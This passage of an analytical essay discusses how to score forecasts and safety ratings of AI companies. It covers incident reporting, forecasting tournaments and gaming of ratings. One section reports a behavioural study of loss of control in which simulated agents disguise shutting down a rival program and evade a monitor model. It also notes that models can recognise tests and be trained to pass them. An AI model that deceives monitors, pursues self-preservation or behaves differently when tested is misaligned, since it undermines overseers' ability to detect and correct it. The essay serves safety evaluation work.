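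Forecasts also need a better benchmark than the base rate. One option is a simple rule that gives a higher probability of an incident to companies that had one the year before. AI forecasting programs could provide another benchmark at little cost. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots on the forecasting site Metaculus. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.935), down from 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Selecting the best bots mattered, because a team of all 274 did much worse.

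A bot might do worse on the questions a regulator would most like to ask, such as how much a company's risk would fall if it stopped testing models on machines with internet access. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that, about a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI forecasters on conditional questions like this and found them significantly worse at these than at ordinary ones. There is also a conflict of interest if the bot runs on a model made by a company it assesses.

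### Finding out what happened

The judge needs to learn about incidents that companies would rather not discuss. Two laws give outsiders more information, though mainly about what companies have promised to do. According to Stelling and colleagues, California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, including how they manage the risks of models used only inside the company. The EU's AI Act places duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks. These developers can show compliance by signing a code of practice, which commits them to giving the EU's AI Office frameworks that meet set criteria.

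The public can read the Californian documents, while the European ones go to a regulator. Both laws also require developers to report certain serious incidents to the authorities, who don't have to publish each report. A judge would need the authorities' help to use these reports, though that help could be as little as confirming a "yes" or "no" for each company.

SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a company violates its own framework. A fine would be public and dated, but fines would be a poor outcome to score ratings against. Stelling and colleagues note that the law leaves unclear what counts as a violation, and they found many frameworks too vague for outsiders to determine whether the company had kept its commitments. Scoring against fines would also penalise the panel for trusting a company that promises to test every model before internal use over one that says it "may consider"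 such tests, because only the first company can break its commitment.

Unequal reporting also means that a proper scoring rule rewards honest forecasts of reported break-ins, not of all break-ins. Suppose company C has a 20 percent chance of a break-in and would discover and report 90 percent of them, while company D has a 40 percent chance and would report 20 percent. The judge will then have an 18 percent chance of recording a break-in at C and an 8 percent chance at D. A forecaster who gives D's true risk of 40 percent expects a Brier score of 0.176, worse than the 0.074 expected from saying 8 percent. After a few years, the forecasters with the best scores would be those who rated C, the safer company, as more than twice as risky as D.

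An organiser could ask separately for the chance that an event happens and the chance that the judge hears of it, but could score only the second answer. Inspecting all companies equally would be better. Auditors or evaluators working inside each company could use the same method to review a random 5 percent of its agents' activity logs. Each break-in they found would represent about 20 in the full logs, and dividing the estimated total by the number of tasks would allow a fair comparison between large and small developers. The evaluators could keep the details confidential and give the judge only the counts.

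This method works better for common incidents than for rare ones. A 5 percent sample would have a 40 percent chance of including at least one break-in if the company had ten, but only a 5 percent chance if it had one. Inspectors would therefore still need to investigate tips and alarms, and record separately which incidents they found that way. They would also depend on the company to keep complete logs and give them access. The comparison would have to leave out customers' own copies of published models.

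Inside access could improve the forecasts as well as the outcomes. An evaluator with access might know that a company had postponed a security repair, which no outside rater could see. Comparing the scores of a panel with such access to those of a panel without it would show how much the information improved the forecasts.

### How well panels have forecast AI

No panel has a scored record on incidents at AI companies, but two have records on AI progress. The older record comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. It brought together superforecasters and specialists in possible threats to humanity (Forecasting Research Institute, *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*). The Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers 38 questions with known answers, out of the tournament's 172. The 169 participants made forecasts on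 topics such as AI test results, renewable energy and nuclear weapons.

They greatly underestimated AI. The table shows the average probability that each group gave to the results that AI systems actually achieved.

| Result | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
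| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Specialists gave these four results an average probability of 24.6 percent, and superforecasters gave them 9.7 percent. All four depended on the same rapid improvement in language models, so they count as fewer than four separate mistakes. The participants were too optimistic about some other technologies. They expected green hydrogen to cost about half of what it did in 2024, and machines to remove at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as they actually did.

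Specialists and superforecasters were about equally accurate across all 38 questions, and both were far more accurate than educated members of the public. But individual participants did not beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of participants' forecasts raised accuracy by about one standard deviation. The evidence that this median beat the no-change rule was weak, and there was no evidence that it beat the trend rule. A panel rating AI companies should therefore publish its median rather than rely on its most famous member, and should have to show that it predicts better than simply repeating last year's figures.

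Forecasters who were more accurate on the tournament's 38 short-term questions didn't appear to hold particular views about catastrophe. Correlations between accuracy and beliefs about various long-term risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

This result counts against dismissing either alarmed or relaxed forecasters as generally inaccurate, but a modest relation between alarm and accuracy could still exist. With 169 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.15 to be statistically significant. Luck also affects scores on 38 questions, which weakens their correlation with other measures. If only 30 percent of the variation in the accuracy scores reflected lasting skill, a true correlation of 0.27 would appear as about 0.15. The next large group of questions will have answers in 2030.

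LEAP's early results show the same underestimation of AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports a survey from November and December 2025 that asked about the hardest problems on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median expert expected the best model to solve 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 percent soon after the survey closed, about five years earlier than the median expert had expected. However, the set contained only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five, and earlier models had already solved three between them.

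In the spring of 2026, LEAP asked experts to forecast a measure from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR estimates the length of software tasks, in human working time, that a model can complete at a given success rate. When the survey opened, the best model had an 80 percent chance of completing tasks that take a person 1.5 hours. The median expert expected this length to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Before the survey closed, METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos.

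These mistakes matter for catastrophe forecasts because experts think the risk is higher if AI progresses faster. In the later LEAP survey, the median expert gave a 2 percent chance of an AI-related catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 if AI progressed slowly until 2030, and 10 percent if it progressed rapidly. If these were the only two possibilities, a forecaster who accepted those estimates and raised the chance of rapid progress from 25 to 50 percent would have to raise the overall risk from 4 to 6 percent. The 2 and 10 percent estimates would remain untested.

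People can disagree widely about those figures. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project in which 22 people who disagreed about AI worked through their differences. The concerned group put the chance of AI causing an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 percent, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12 percent. Ten years without a catastrophe would do little to settle the disagreement. If the 20 percent were spread evenly over the period, an observer who initially gave each group a 50 percent chance of being right would still give the concerned group 49 percent after those ten years. Scores on proxy events are more likely to be informative within a decade, provided that the two groups forecast those events differently.

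### A statistical rival without catastrophes

A statistical model of AI catastrophes would have no past cases to fit, so the nearest equivalent combines tests of how AI models behave. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, measured 13 aspects of behaviour with 29 sets of tasks. They grouped these into misaligned motive, such as a drive for self-preservation, harmful capability, such as skill at cyberattacks, and evasion of monitoring, such as deception. Their score multiplies the three:

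loss-of-control score = motive × capability × evasion

A model with 0.4 for motive, 0.6 for capability and 0.4 for evasion would score 0.096. A model with no harmful aims, or no ability to act on them, would score zero, which avoids the weakness of indices that add up points. The score is not a probability, so the highest in the study, 0.17, doesn't mean a 17 percent chance of any outcome.

Huang and colleagues tested the score on 13 models in simulated environments. They wrote 20 scenarios with 20 variants each. In one scenario, an agent short of memory could shut down a competing program and disguise this as routine maintenance. A case counted as a failure only if the agent achieved the harmful goal and a monitor model did not notice. Models with higher scores failed more often, with a correlation of 0.84. For individual combinations of model and scenario, the correlation was 0.57.

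The first figure is high but imprecise. With 13 models, its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.54 to 0.95, and five of the models belong to Alibaba's Qwen family, so the 13 are not fully independent. The researchers also built each scenario from one aspect of each factor, so the tests and the simulations already had much in common. In at least one example, the agent was instructed to hide a copy of dangerous code and did so. Obeying a harmful instruction is a weakness, but it is different from a model forming such an aim by itself.

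The study is better evidence of convergent validity than of predictive validity, since it shows that two kinds of laboratory test largely agree. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they used simulations instead of real losses of control, and they call for more realistic simulations. Their score also leaves out the developer's safeguards. The score could still become a useful competitor to expert panels. Researchers could publish it for every major model at release and later compare it with the rate of break-ins that inspectors found in the logs. Experts could forecast the same rate on the same day, and an evaluator could compare the accuracy of both.

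### Using ratings that nobody has scored

Until then, companies can still use ratings as checklists, which doesn't require the ratings to predict anything. On risk governance, for example, the median framework in Stelling and colleagues' study scored 20 percent, but a company that matched the best competitor on each criterion would score 75 percent. A company near the median would find it hard to claim that the practices needed to close that gap are impossible, because competitors' frameworks already include them. Those practices may not reduce risk, however. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) finds no stable scientific consensus in this field and warns that some emerging safety practices may undermine established ways of managing risk. A checklist should therefore change as evidence arrives.

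Changing the list of indicators makes scores harder to compare over time, as the Index's new indicator on incidents did, unless the rating organisation also scores the old evidence on the new list. Comparisons over time are valuable even without predictions. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their commitments without clearly explaining why, and a reader who saw only the latest version of a policy would not notice the change.

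Once a rating affects a company's reputation, the company has a reason to raise its score with as little effort as possible. A framework that mentioned all 65 of SaferAI's practices in sparse detail, and committed the company to very little, would score 25 percent overall, enough for third place among the twelve companies. Seven of the twelve scored zero on the involvement of internal auditors, so each could gain points there by mentioning them vaguely without appointing any.

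Behavioural tests are harder to satisfy with words, but developers can train models to pass them. Huang and colleagues trained one Qwen model on examples aimed at its weak points, and its failure rate in the simulations fell from 32 to 25 percent. A developer could do the same before a public test, which might make the model safer in general or only teach it to handle situations like those in the test. Models may also recognise a test. The 13 models scored 0.71 on average for awareness of their situation, so good behaviour in a known test may not carry over to ordinary use. Testers can reduce both problems by keeping some tests secret and replacing them often.

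Regulators might also use low ratings to decide which companies to inspect. This can make an uninformative rating look accurate. Suppose two companies each have ten hidden incidents, and inspectors visit only the lower-rated one and find five of its incidents. The record will show five incidents at that company and none at the other, although the ratings contained no information. Ratings that trigger inspections therefore need a control group of companies inspected at random. A regulator that oversees nine companies and can inspect three a year could choose the two that worry it most and pick the third at random from the other seven, whatever their ratings.
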